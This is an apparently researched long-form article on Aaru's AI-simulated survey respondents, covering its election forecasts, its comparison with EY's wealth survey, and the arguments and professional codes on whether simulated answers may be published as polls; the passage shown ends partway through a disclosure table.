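Aaru was two years old when its findings appeared in Axios. Ned Koh, then 19, and Cameron Fink, then 18, founded the company in March 2024 with John Kessler, who at 15 was too young to sit on its board, according to *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026). Koh had dropped out of Harvard and earlier done research at MIT and Northwestern, according to Slush's conference biography *Ned Koh*. Kessler, now the chief technology officer, had worked on simulation at MIT's City Science Lab. Aaru's *What we're doing here* also lists the US Census Bureau and NORC, the institute behind the AP-NORC polls, among the places its team comes from.

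In December 2025 Aaru raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion, more than 100 times its annual recurring revenue. Some investors paid a lower price, so the average valuation was below $1 billion. Redpoint Ventures led the round, which Bartlett, Wiener and Jomaa (2026) put at $80 million in *A Step Towards Predicting the Future*. They announced the investment on 22 April, about two weeks after the New York Times essay.

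Most of the clients Aaru talks about are businesses, including McDonald's, the drug company Bayer and the advertising group Interpublic. The consultancy Accenture is an investor, and the accounting and consulting firm EY is a partner. Aaru also works in politics, and Key quotes its boast that its technology is "used to select candidates for office". Heartland Forward had used Aaru before the maternal health project, to gauge attitudes to AI across 20 states, according to EY's *How AI simulation accelerates growth in wealth and asset management*.

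Aaru does not appear to have commented publicly on the Axios story, and Roytburg's profile of Koh, published in Fortune three months later, does not mention it. The method statement in Heartland Forward's results sheet includes an assurance that the approach is not subject to bias. Silver Bulletin attributes that statement to Aaru, which sells the approach.

The episode has not visibly slowed Aaru's business. The company had 44 employees in the summer of 2026, according to Built In's *Aaru*, a recruitment page. *US-based AI prediction ‘unicorn’ opens Singapore office to target regional customers* (Leow, 2026) reported that Aaru registered a subsidiary in Singapore in September. It also reported that Aaru plans to hire sales staff there rather than engineers, and to seek customers among Asian consumer goods makers.

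### How Aaru builds a simulation

For the 2024 election, Aaru used census and other demographic data to create at least a thousand agents per key state, each with hundreds of personality traits. It gave every agent the news that such a person might see, up to midnight on the Sunday before the vote, and then asked how the agent would vote. Chua (2024) described the procedure in *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*, published by Semafor, a news site that had asked Aaru for a public test.

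Aaru has since published a longer account, *How a simulation works*. The company combines public statistics on population, work, health and prices with licensed data, such as anonymised card transactions, records of which places people visit, and search trends. Clients can add their own data.

Aaru then has to combine these traits into believable people. Suppose that half the adults in a town are over 65 and half have jobs. A program that drew age and work separately would match both totals, but it would make a quarter of the adults working people over 65, even if the real share were one in twenty. Matching traits in pairs does not fully solve this. In some countries, women leave paid work in their early thirties to look after children and men do not. A model can match the employment rates for each age and each sex but still put those women's absences at the wrong ages, because the pattern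 appears only when age, sex and work are taken together.

A hundred traits form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, but most of these combinations add nothing. Aaru tests which ones improve the fit to real data, keeps those, and draws its agents from the resulting network. During training, it compares the model with observed evidence on how a trait changes one person's response and how the whole population divides. Both comparisons matter because a model can fit individuals but drift from the true totals, or reach those totals with incoherent people.

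This is a sensible way to build an artificial population, and census statisticians would recognise the problem. Aaru has published much less about how an agent with the right age, job and shopping habits arrives at an answer. It does not name the language models it uses. Koh did not tell Fortune what the system's architecture is or how it reduces partisanship. Aaru writes that it tests the system on data withheld from development, but the only results from those tests on the page are in a summary of a study with EY.

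The missing step matters especially for Heartland Forward's questions. Aaru says it trains on outcomes, meaning what people do, because people describe themselves badly. "People lie," Koh told Fortune, giving alcohol as an example. Sales records can correct what drinkers tell a pollster, but no such record shows whether people trust nurses about maternal health or think maternal mortality is a serious problem. For most questions of that kind, the only available check is what people say when asked, which Aaru regards as unreliable.

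### The 2024 election forecast

On 2 November 2024, three days before the presidential election, Aaru gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, and Silver Bulletin gave her 48.2%. Aaru later took down its forecast page, but Chua had published Aaru's odds on the eve of the vote for seven swing states and three Senate races.

| Contest | Aaru's favourite | Chance of winning | Actual winner |
|---|---|---|---|
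| Arizona | Trump | 73.3% | Trump |
| North Carolina | Trump | 62.1% | Trump |
| Georgia | Trump | 61.8% | Trump |
| Michigan | Harris | 63.3% | Trump |
| Nevada | Harris | 53.4% | Trump |
| Pennsylvania | Harris | 52.4% | Trump |
| Wisconsin | Harris | 50.9% | Trump |
| Montana (Senate) | Sheehy | 92.5% | Sheehy |
| Nebraska (Senate) | Fischer | 93.6% | Fischer |
| Ohio (Senate) | Brown | 54.2% | Moreno |

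Aaru had the wrong favourite in four of the seven swing states. Counting misses is a harsh way to grade it, though, since a 50.9% chance is barely a prediction. Forecasters often use the Brier score instead:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the chance the forecaster gave an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Over the seven swing states, Aaru scored 0.226, slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every state would have scored. But swing states tend to move together, so seven results in one election are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

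Fink defended the forecast the day after the election. "Statistically speaking, we're within the margin of error — so we did well," he said in Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024). He also said that "a coin flip is a coin flip". The second point is fair, because a forecast close to even is compatible with either result.

A margin of error applies only to random samples of people, and Aaru had not sampled any people. A pollster's margin also applies to vote shares, whereas Aaru's published figures for the states were chances of winning. If a poll puts Harris on 51% with a margin of three points and she gets 49%, the result is within the margin. A forecast that gives her a 53% chance of winning Nevada has no such margin for a loss to fall within.

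Fink also told Semafor that AI polling was "still more accurate" than traditional polling. Aaru's forecast was so close to a tie that Trump's win does not discredit it, but that closeness also makes the forecast useless as evidence for Fink's claim. Polls of people had pointed to a near-tie too. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) found that most swing-state surveys put the gap between the candidates within the margin of sampling error. Nationally, Aaru gave Trump a 49.5% chance of winning and Silver Bulletin gave him 51.8%, and the result of one election cannot show which forecast was more accurate.

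Aaru has since claimed a much better result in New York. Roytburg reports that it simulated all of the nearly two million voters in the city's mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. It is unclear which contest Aaru simulated, because only about one million people voted in the Democratic primary of June 2025, while about two million voted in the general election that November. Roytburg also does not report which count Aaru nearly matched, or whether anyone outside the company saw the prediction before the vote.

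### The comparison with EY's wealth survey

Aaru's main evidence is a test with EY, which surveys wealthy investors about their finances. The 2025 survey covered about 3,600 people in more than 30 markets, took six months and cost at least a million dollars. In August 2025 EY asked Aaru to recreate it with simulated investors. Aaru says that its simulation took a day and that it did not see the survey's results until the simulation was complete.

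The two companies compared 53 single-choice questions. The median Spearman correlation was 0.90, and the average difference was 7.1 percentage points per question. A Spearman correlation compares rankings. Aaru does not spell out what it ranked, but most likely it put each question's answers in order of popularity, once for the survey and once for the simulation. If d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers, then

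correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / ( n(n² − 1) )

When a question has five answers, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.90. The simulation therefore put the answers to the typical question in nearly the right order, which is a respectable result for one day of work. But the measure ignores how far apart the answers are. If people split 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5% and the simulation splits 70, 15, 8, 4 and 3%, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, although the simulation is 30 points off on the most popular answer. EY writes of a "median correlation of 90%", which a reader could easily take to mean that 90% of the answers were right. The average gap of 7.1 points is more informative. A random sample of 3,600 has a margin of error of 1.6 points, so two surveys of that size would rarely differ by that much through chance alone.

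EY and Aaru argue that where the simulation departed from the survey, it was often the survey that was wrong. They give figures for two questions:

| Question | Survey | Simulation | Real-world figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs keeping their parents' financial adviser | 82% | 43% | 20–30% |
| Preferring a single financial provider | 69% | 37% | 33% |

The example about heirs is the better one. People do overstate their loyalty, especially when a question asks them to imagine a parent's death, and 43% is much closer to the truth than 82%. But the survey may have been more informative than the 82% suggests. InvestmentNews' *Clients need you to bring your wealth transfer A-game* reported in May 2025 that almost half had said they were only "somewhat likely" to stay. If the 82% includes those people, as seems probable, the share giving a firmer answer was between a third and 45%, depending on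 whether "almost half" refers to all respondents or only to those who expected to stay. An analyst who discounted the "somewhat likely" answers, as market researchers often do, would have got about as close as Aaru did.

The example about single providers compares a survey of what people would prefer with the share of rich people who use only one adviser. Someone with three advisers can truthfully say they would prefer one. If 69% do prefer a single provider, 37% is the wrong answer to the survey's question.

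Silver Bulletin objects that the exercise "didn't involve any sort of prediction being made ahead of time". The real-world figures came from existing industry studies, and the published accounts do not mention a list, made before the run, of questions on which the simulation should beat the survey. Without such a list, Aaru could count agreement as proof that it reproduces surveys and disagreement as proof that it improves on them. In its newer account of its method, Aaru says that it sets the criteria for each project before anyone interprets the results. This would largely answer the objection if Aaru also published the criteria.

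The blinding also has a weakness, because EY (2025) had published the survey's findings on 20 May, three months before Aaru's run. Neither company explains how those findings were kept out of a system that draws on current data. Aaru may well have kept them from its agents, and a model that had copied the survey would be unlikely to answer 43% where the survey found 82%. EY also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it invites readers to contact its "AI Simulation team".

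### Why a rough forecast could still be useful

Aaru advertises simulation on its home page as "more accurate than any survey or traditional research". In its company profile, it claims only that simulations "often" predict behaviour better than asking people does. To establish either claim, Aaru would need to publish a series of predictions before the outcomes are known and compare them with surveys taken at the same time, which it has not done.

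Many people who favour simulated respondents make a more modest claim, that a model can forecast roughly and cheaply what people would say if asked. Even EY, which writes of a "paradigm shift", concludes that simulation can "complement" traditional research. Chua argued in 2024 that Aaru need only be about as accurate as the polls to beat them on speed and price. For some purposes it could be less accurate and still be worth buying. A charity with forty possible slogans, for example, is unlikely to pay to test them all on people, but it could simulate all forty and then ask people about the best three.

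The same reasoning applies to questions too narrow for any poll. In *Using AI for Political Polling*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, Berger, Schneier and colleagues imagine a strategist who wants the views of married, retirement-age men in rural Illinois who have no degree and lost a job in the last recession. A national poll of 1,000 people might include none of them. The strategist could also try several versions of a policy on the same agents and ask follow-up questions, as often as needed. Secrecy is another attraction. Key points out that businesses already use simulated audiences to test ideas they do not want leaked, and that a government preparing a budget might like to do the same.

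Berger and colleagues also start from the problems of ordinary polling. They note that response rates are falling and that some people who do respond hide their views or repeat their party's line. Agents, they write, "always pick up the phone". This helps more with reaching people than with bias, because a model learns from what people have written and done, and those who avoid pollsters may also leave less of that data.

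Aaru makes its boldest promises about groups that are hard to survey, including rich households, policymakers and people on GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. Koh says people on these drugs often hide it even from their families and are "not going to tell your study". Purchase records could well give a better count of users than a questionnaire, but they are a poorer guide to what users think. Mistakes about such groups are also the hardest to catch, because there are few reliable human answers to check against. Koh argues that training on behaviour avoids the biases that rivals import with survey data. But behavioural records have their own biases. For example, people who pay cash leave fewer records, and Aaru acknowledges coverage gaps and bias among its model's limits.

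Berger and colleagues ran a small test with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Its answers on abortion and the Supreme Court resembled those of real respondents, but it failed badly on American involvement in Ukraine. Liberal agents mostly opposed involvement and compared it to the Iraq war, while conservative agents supported it, the reverse of what people said after Russia's invasion in 2022. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before the invasion.

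Their remedy is to let each agent read current news before answering, as Aaru's agents did in 2024. The news would certainly have told the agents about the invasion, but they might not have inferred that the parties had changed sides unless it included polls showing this. Berger and colleagues also expect that models will learn to detect when their answers are uncertain and then call on human respondents, so that "AI will fill out the survey" and humans will fill the gaps. The scheme depends on this ability, and Ukraine is a discouraging example because the wrong answers were the ones most experts would have expected a year or two earlier.

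Berger and colleagues see limits to where such forecasts would help. Errors of a few points matter a great deal in a close election, but a campaign can tolerate them when it wants to know which groups respond best to which message. Heartland Forward used its figures partly for that purpose, to choose its messengers, but it also published them as a national poll. The researchers had expected campaigns to keep such results internal at first, and news organisations to rely on traditional polls until AI correctly predicted a major election that pollsters got wrong.

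Some researchers have found simulated respondents unreliable. Ben Warner, a co-founder of the British start-up Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that their failures show only that their own systems do not work, and that a company that spends far more time and money on "this complex set of machinery" may succeed. His logic is sound, since the failure of a simple prompt does not prove that a more complex system would fail. Silver Bulletin's writer had some sympathy with the argument, since academics are not especially good at forecasting elections either. He reported that Warner had shown him a comparison in which Electric Twin reproduced survey answers more accurately than the method in a recent academic paper.

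The argument removes an objection but doesn't show that any particular commercial system works. That evidence has to come from the companies, which have reasons to keep their methods private and publicise their best results. Warner's comparison helps, but it is private and concerns a different product from Aaru's. Electric Twin often starts with a client's data on several thousand real people and predicts how they would answer one more question, which is easier than simulating a country from census tables and card transactions.

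Warner disagrees with Aaru's view that simulating people is better than asking them. He compares polls and simulations to different tools and warns against using a saw to do a hammer's job. He would recommend his system for modelling turnout, but he told Silver Bulletin that other data would "probably" not predict whom people will vote for more accurately than asking them.

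## The case that a simulation is not a poll

Many critics of simulated polling would agree with Warner that polls and simulations are like different tools. Some also accept that language models predict people's answers well, or soon will. The critics object to publishing the prediction as a poll, and several of their reasons would hold even if the prediction were accurate.

### The argument of the Times essay

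In the essay that made the Axios story widely known, Weatherby and Recht argue, in a passage Tangermann quotes, that survey data have value only "insofar as it summarizes the beliefs and opinions of actual humans". On this view, Heartland Forward's 88% would be useless as a report of opinion even if 88% of Americans did think maternal mortality was a serious problem. The model learned from the writing of millions of people, but they wrote at other times, mostly about other things, and nobody chose them to represent American adults. This weakens the possible reply that the model's answers summarise human beliefs too.

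Weatherby and Recht also warn about bias. A pollster can skew a result by how they word a question or whom they choose to count. Simulation removes few of these choices, since someone still has to write the question and pick the personas, and it adds any distortions from the model.

Their third concern is that simulated polls could "influence public opinion itself, rather than merely to report what the public thinks". Real polls can also do this, for instance when donors abandon a trailing candidate, but their influence starts with answers that people gave. A simulated majority could sway people even if no real majority existed. There is no evidence that the maternal health figures changed anyone's mind, so the concern is about what could happen if such figures became common. Recht has since taught a seminar on forecasting, and in *Beyond the Forecast* (2026) he lists among the seminar's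 themes how forecasts "acquire authority and shape the world they predict".

The essay attacks modern polling as well as simulation. When it came out, Recht explained the reasoning in a blog post, which Theory of Computing Report republished as *Unreal Is Here* (2026). He argued that so few people answer polls that pollsters already rely on statistical models to correct their samples, and that the news media now treat polls mainly as a way to predict elections. If prediction is the only goal, he wrote, dropping the expensive interviews "feels like a logical conclusion". He added that he and Weatherby consider the polling industry "harmful to the public sphere".

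They had already attacked election polling and forecasting after the 2024 election. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, replied that surveys are "pretty good" though imperfect. The people who run polling averages mostly agree, and they oppose simulated polls because they want to protect real ones.

### What polls are for

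G. Elliott Morris, who ran the ChatGPT experiments for Verasight, also wrote FiftyPlusOne's policy of leaving simulated polls out of its averages. He argues first that a poll has to involve talking to people because of what polls are for. George Gallup wanted them to "take the pulse of democracy", and the political scientist Sidney Verba valued surveys because they give everyone an equal chance to be heard. Morris thinks simulations are useful for many things and may become very accurate, perhaps soon, but he would still not call them polls.

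If a hospital scandal turned half of Tennessee against physicians tomorrow, a pollster who called people there next week would find lower trust, because some of those who had lost trust would answer. A simulated figure would fall only if the model received news of the scandal and correctly predicted how people would react.

Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center makes a similar argument. She says leaders learn from polls what hardships people are going through and what they want the government to do. AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, she says, but asking real people would still be a "core philosophical point of polling". Pew has experimented with simulated respondents but does not report their answers as opinion. Deane (2026) sets out Pew's current rules in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. They permit using AI to write code and categorize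 open-ended answers, but forbid using it to "create or model synthetic public opinion".

But few modern polls meet Verba's ideal. When only about 1.4% of the people called give an interview, or when respondents sign themselves up on a website, people do not have an equal chance to be heard. Morris himself argues in *All polls are models now* (2026), a post in his newsletter Strength In Numbers, that random selection no longer separates good polls from bad. He cites an analysis of the 2024 presidential race in which probability polls missed the margin between the candidates by 3.3 points on average. Non-probability polls missed by 4.1 points, but those from firms that were open about their methods missed by only 2.3.

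The argument from purpose therefore supports a smaller claim than Verba's. In a poll, members of the public answer, and they can contradict what the pollster and the client expected. A model can also surprise its user, so the Democratic pollster John Hagner was overgeneralizing when he told Silver Bulletin that with simulation "you're asking the machine to tell you what you already believe". But a campaign that gets a surprising result from a simulation still has to ask people to find out whether the result reflects the public or the model.

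### Why simulated polls do not average out

Morris's second argument is statistical. A polling average is more accurate than a single poll because different pollsters make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel. If k polls each have a typical error of s points, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, then

typical error of the average = s × √( ρ + (1 − ρ) / k )

If ten polls each have a typical error of six points and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is typically off by about 1.9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the average is off by 5.3 points, and averaging a thousand such polls would only reduce that to 5.2. Real polls share some errors too, and Morris claims only that their mistakes are "not perfectly shared across firms". He expects simulations to share far more because they use the same public text, similar assumptions about demographic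 groups and often the same earlier polls. Simulations also have no sampling error in the usual sense, so a forecaster cannot tell from the number of simulated respondents how much to trust the result.

Later in the year, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* by giving sixteen language models 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training. They called a model "worth" r respondents if its predictions were, on average, as accurate as a random sample of r people. Each model was worth between 7 and 49 respondents. The sixteen together were worth 50, one more than the best model alone, but would have been worth 331 if their errors had been unrelated.

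Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. On an older set of surveys, when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) ran six mostly older models on questions from twelve countries and found that they shared 58% of their error variance. Much of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when he compared countries. A simulation might therefore be better at comparing groups than at estimating a national percentage, though the improvement in his data was modest.

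Bang and colleagues' results also answer part of Morris's objection, since they show that a forecaster can estimate from past surveys how much information a model adds. If a poll has n random respondents and the forecaster counts a simulation as w more, the combined estimate is as accurate as a random sample of

(n + w)² / (n + w² / r)

people. The best choice is to set w equal to r, which turns a poll of 1,000 into the equivalent of 1,049 when the model is worth 49. But a simulated poll usually comes with a sample size in the thousands. If the forecaster took that at face value and counted the simulation as another 1,000 people, the combined estimate would be only as good as a sample of about 187. Real polls fall short of random samples, so the actual loss would be smaller. Bang and colleagues also tested models without web search and did not test commercial systems such as Aaru's, which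 may share fewer errors.

Polling averages can also adjust for unusual pollsters. Silver Bulletin estimates each firm's "house effect", or how far its polls tend to differ from everyone else's, and subtracts some or all of it. A forecaster could do the same for a simulator that always favoured Democrats by four points. The simulation would then affect the average mostly through changes in its results over time. If those results changed because the company had fed it the latest polls, the average would count those polls twice.

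This double counting can lead to what Morris calls a feedback loop, in which simulations draw on polls and polls draw on simulations until "actual public opinion ends up lost". In the following invented example, support for a policy falls from 60% to 50% in October. One pollster interviews people and gets the right answer each time. Three companies publish simulations that return the previous month's average.

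| Month | Poll of people | Each simulation | Average of everything published |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| October | 50% | 60% | 57.5% |
| November | 50% | 57.5% | 55.6% |
| December | no poll | 55.6% | 55.6% |

While the pollster keeps interviewing, the average moves slowly towards the truth. In December the pollster stops, perhaps because clients prefer the cheaper product, and the average stays at 55.6% whatever the public thinks. It would look very reliable, because all three sources agree.

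Real simulators are less crude, but the best model in Bang and colleagues' tests still stayed close to old poll results. They took 44 questions that a weekly poll had repeated within five weeks and showed the model the earlier result for each. The model changed that result by less than one point on average. This was usually sensible, because opinion rarely moves much in two weeks, and the model's estimates were somewhat more accurate than the old results alone. But staying close to the old result is risky in the unusual weeks when opinion does move, which is also when people most want a new poll.

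### Polls as a source of new data

Silver Bulletin makes a slightly different distinction from Morris. It describes polling as "fundamentally a data collection process" and says that silicon sampling produces no new data, only a prediction of what a poll would find. That isn't quite right for a company like Aaru, whose data on card transactions and search trends may be newer than any poll. But these data are about what people buy and look up. Nobody has answered the client's question, so the simulation provides no new data on it.

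Nate Silver argued that original data become more valuable as AI makes statistical inference cheaper. His example is young Black men who voted for Donald Trump, a group that pollsters find hard to reach. A model may estimate their views reasonably well from past elections and other surveys, but it would miss any change in those views. If Silver were running a campaign, he would spend more on finding a representative sample of these voters, then hire analysts who would use AI to help interpret data that his competitors lacked.

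Bang and colleagues' results support him. On questions from a weekly American poll, the best model was about as informative as 31 respondents. Adding twelve other models added the equivalent of 1.5 respondents. Showing the model real results from three other questions in the same survey added 7, and showing it half the survey added 19. Everyone can buy the same models, so only the real answers would give one campaign an advantage over another.

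These results also suggest that mixing people and models can work, but FiftyPlusOne excludes mixtures too. A March 2026 poll shows why a polling average might exclude them. The Public Sentiment Institute, a small polling group, added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents. By the usual formula, the margin of error is 5.1 points for 373 people and 4.4 for 487, so counting the agents makes the poll look more precise without any more interviews. According to Silver Bulletin, even Warner did not find this approach particularly defensible. A more careful hybrid could avoid the problem by publishing the human answers separately, which would make the statistical case for excluding it much weaker.

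### The objection that polls are models too

The best reply to the critics is that modern polls also depend heavily on modelling. Morris accepts this, and guesses that polls are now at least 50% or 60% modelling. When he reanalysed his own 2026 surveys, the Democratic lead in the race for Congress ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points, depending on which of the equally defensible targets he used for the share of Democrats and Republicans.

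Likely-voter screens can matter more. A pollster who wants to predict an election has to decide which respondents will vote, based on their stated plans or their voting records. Morris took one firm's interviews from Wisconsin's August primary and reweighted them to resemble the people who usually vote in such primaries. The error in the candidates' margin fell from about 24 points in the raw data to about 10. The pollster Swasey (2026), in *Polling has become a playground for grifters, liars, and frauds*, adds that a firm running a web poll has to decide what it believes the electorate will look like before it knows how many people of each kind to recruit.

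MRP, short for multilevel regression and poststratification, goes further by estimating opinion in places or groups where pollsters have interviewed very few people. Suppose a national survey of 20,000 includes only five women over 65 from one congressional district, and four of them support a policy. Five answers are too few to conclude that 80% of such women support it. The pollster instead fits a statistical model to all 20,000 answers to learn how support varies with age, sex, education and region, and the model might estimate that 58% of these women support the policy. The pollster makes an estimate like this for every group in the district, then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its size in the census.

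A simulated topline is calculated with the same sum, so a defender of simulation can fairly ask why a probability from a regression is acceptable when one from a language model is not.

Recht pushes the point as far as it will go. In *Polls Without People* (2026), he describes a standard method in which a pollster combines a model's predictions with a correction from interviews:

estimate = average prediction for the whole population + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people interviewed

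A model might predict that 60% of adults trust physicians, both in the whole population and in a random sample. If only 52% of the sample say they do, the correction is minus eight points and the estimate is 52%. Recht observes that a pollster who really believes in the model "can throw the survey correction out altogether". He means this as a criticism of polling, but it is also the strongest argument for companies like Aaru, because a good enough model would make the correction close to zero.

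Critics reply that researchers need the correction to find out whether the model is good enough. Hou and Wang (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that extra simulated answers cannot show this, because measuring the gap between the model and the public requires answers from people. MRP also differs from a full simulation, in which nobody has answered the question. Its regression estimates probabilities from people who did answer it in that survey, although few of them may live in the district concerned.

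This reply is right, but it depends on the interviews being reasonably representative. If the people who refuse differ from those who answer, the correction will be wrong too. The 2020 American National Election Study had a response rate of 36.7%, far above that of media polls, but still overstated Joe Biden's lead by 6.7 points because Trump supporters were less likely to take part. Morris cites a Pew study in which the best adjustment method removed only about 30% of the bias in the original samples. The people who respond therefore still largely determine the result, which would not be true if polls were simply models.

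Silver Bulletin also applies its rule to MRP. It excludes "polls" that use MRP to blend or smooth their data, and it calls the method misleading when practitioners suggest that they collected original data in every state or district. It accepts ordinary weighting, which is on a continuum with MRP, so another forecaster could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. But excluding MRP shows that the objection is not simply to AI. A polling average does its own smoothing and works best with unsmoothed data.

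### Measuring opinion and forecasting it

Recht returned to the subject on 29 October in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), where he asked whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A forecast predicts a future outcome, such as how many ballots a candidate will receive, while a measurement requires something that already exists and can be quantified. He accepted simulation as a way of forecasting, writing, "For prediction, LLMs are excellent," and citing new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which language models predicted the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy.

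This is a large concession from one of the method's best-known critics, but it helps Heartland Forward's case less than that of a company forecasting elections or sales. A company can eventually check an election forecast against the vote count, but a simulation of Heartland Forward's questions can only forecast what a poll would find.

Recht is almost as doubtful about the polls. He argues that a century after the journalist Walter Lippmann wrote about public opinion, no one has satisfactorily explained what it means to measure it. A survey can count how many people said yes without showing what they meant. When Pew found that simulated and real samples gave different answers, Recht asked which was right, and whether a survey panel's answers should be the standard.

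The answer depends on what the client wants to know. A survey has no special authority on what people will do, and Aaru may sometimes be right to trust behaviour over answers. But a survey, whatever its faults, is the standard for measuring what people say when asked. Heartland Forward published claims about what people say, namely that Americans "view" a problem as serious and "trust" certain messengers. Pollsters know that such answers shift with the wording, as they did in the polls about military strength and diplomacy, but they discovered this about people by asking them.

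## Whether a label is enough

Many researchers fall between Aaru, which claims to beat surveys, and Morris, who will not count simulations as polls. They accept simulated answers for limited purposes, as long as whoever publishes them labels them plainly and checks them against people's actual answers. Tewari argues for using AI openly without letting it replace human respondents. Some people who build simulators agree. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), a technical paper on improving the method, warns against presenting simulated output as genuine public opinion or using it in place of real surveys.

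### Limited purposes

The safest use of simulated respondents is testing a questionnaire. Suppose a survey on maternal health asks whether respondents have given birth and should skip the questions about labour for those who say no. A programming mistake could send men to those questions. If a model fills in the questionnaire a thousand times under different personas, the researcher can find the mistake before any person takes the survey. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the model's answers resemble the public's.

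Other uses depend much more on accurate answers. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by a task force of the pollsters' association AAPOR, ranks simulated respondents as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. It says the risks are particularly serious when simulated respondents are used for more than "clearly labeled pretesting, pilot work, or exploratory diagnostics".

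Jenny Marlar, who co-chaired the task force, works at Gallup, which is trying the method itself. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel gave in-depth interviews, which the start-up Simile used to build agents. Gallup compares the agents' answers with those of real panel members. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that the early results were close enough to justify continuing, especially on questions near the topics of the interviews. They hope to use agents to refine hypotheses, try out questions and anticipate how groups might react to something new. But Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates, and it promises never to present them in "language that implies direct human measurement".

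*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for when a political party can simulate a focus group, a kind of exploratory research in which six to ten people discuss a topic with a moderator. The rules depend first on what the party wants from the discussion. If it wants to see how people form their views by talking to each other, the paper rules out simulation entirely, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, slip out of character and lose minority views. If the party only wants to compare messages, the answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how closely the simulated voters are based on data about real ones. Personas invented by a chatbot are good enough for low-stakes internal work. When the stakes are highest, a simulation can suggest what to test, but the party should not act before hearing from real people.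 Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told the journalist Laura Karpas that internal brainstorming carries almost no risk, but that a party should never decide whether to enter an alliance on the basis of a simulation (*Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, 2026).

By these rules, Heartland Forward could reasonably have used Aaru to draw up a shortlist of messengers for its campaign. Aaru bases its agents on population data, so they are better grounded than characters a chatbot makes up, and the campaign could have dropped a poor messenger later. Telling governors and the press what Americans think is a different use, because it treats the output as evidence. One weakness of the rules is that the strategist who judges the risk is often the person who wants the quick answer. Novelli and colleagues also worry about "results shopping", in which a party faction commissions simulations until one gives the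 result it wants. Readers could see an accurate label on that last simulation and still not know about the others.

Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine for political consultants, published a similar argument on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Allen Porter (2026) imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The answer may be right, he writes, but "no voter actually gave it". He thinks answers that sound reasonable are the most dangerous, since nobody would be fooled by ridiculous ones. The Axios story fits his argument well because most people would expect a majority to trust their own doctors, so an editor had little reason to ask where the finding came from.

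Porter accepts that simulations sometimes match human answers, and cites a Chilean study in which simulated answers did very well on some questions about trust and less well on others. He concludes that nobody can take accuracy for granted. The middle view's second condition, checking against people, addresses this, but it is the expensive one. A client who has to put every question to people before trusting the simulated answers has paid for a poll anyway. Simulation saves money only if accuracy on some questions is good evidence of accuracy on others, and Rothschild and colleagues warn researchers not to assume that good performance carries over to a new task or lasts. Gallup plans to measure both problems by testing how fast accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics and as the agents go out of date. Until somebody has such measurements for Aaru's system, checking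 it on one subject gives little evidence of its accuracy on another.

The cost of a check was not much of an obstacle for Heartland Forward, since the same campaign paid for a survey of 1,001 voters four months later. If it had asked a similar sample a few of Aaru's questions in March, it could have published the human answers and used the simulation for the small groups that the sample could not cover.

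### What the professional codes require

An international code already covered simulated data when Heartland Forward published its results. The International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a global association of market researchers, had revised their joint code the year before. Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* lists the spread of AI and synthetic data among the main changes in research since the previous revision, in 2016. Under ICC/ESOMAR (2025), researchers *and clients* "must disclose whether AI, synthetic data, or other emerging techniques" played a significant role, and how far humans oversaw the work. The public must also get enough information to judge the conclusions, in a form ordinary readers can easily understand. Researcher and client share responsibility for making sure published results do not mislead.

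AAPOR's rules came slightly too late for this case. AAPOR's *Proposed Revision of Code of Professional Ethics Summary* (2026) carries the date 23 March, four days after the Axios interview, which is almost certainly too soon for the story to have prompted it. Members adopted the changes in June. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now defines respondents as human beings and has this to say about the words "poll" and "survey":

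> These terms should not be used to describe data created through artificial intelligence.

Anyone who includes simulated cases in a study of public opinion must disclose that AI generated them and describe how. AAPOR also wants readers to be able to find these details without going through several links. The Insights Association, a US trade body for market researchers, has been considering how its existing code applies. Courtright writes in *Code in Action* that the aim is neither to slow innovation nor to endorse it uncritically.

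These organisations have limited power over a company like Aaru. AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow its code, whether or not they are members, and ICC/ESOMAR extend theirs to everyone involved in a research project. But a professional body's main sanction is its disapproval, which may not matter to a technology company with few ties to the profession.

The codes also leave out journalists. Axios normally describes the method when it reports a poll, but it seems to do so only when it recognises something as a poll. A newsroom would catch more cases if it did the same for any claim about what share of people think something. The reporter could start by asking how many people had answered, which in the March case was none.

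### Applying the list to the March results

Rothschild and colleagues' list of required disclosures suits this case best because it deals specifically with AI. They published it in May, so Heartland Forward could not have followed it, but readers needed the same information in March.

| Required disclosure | What Heartland Forward published |
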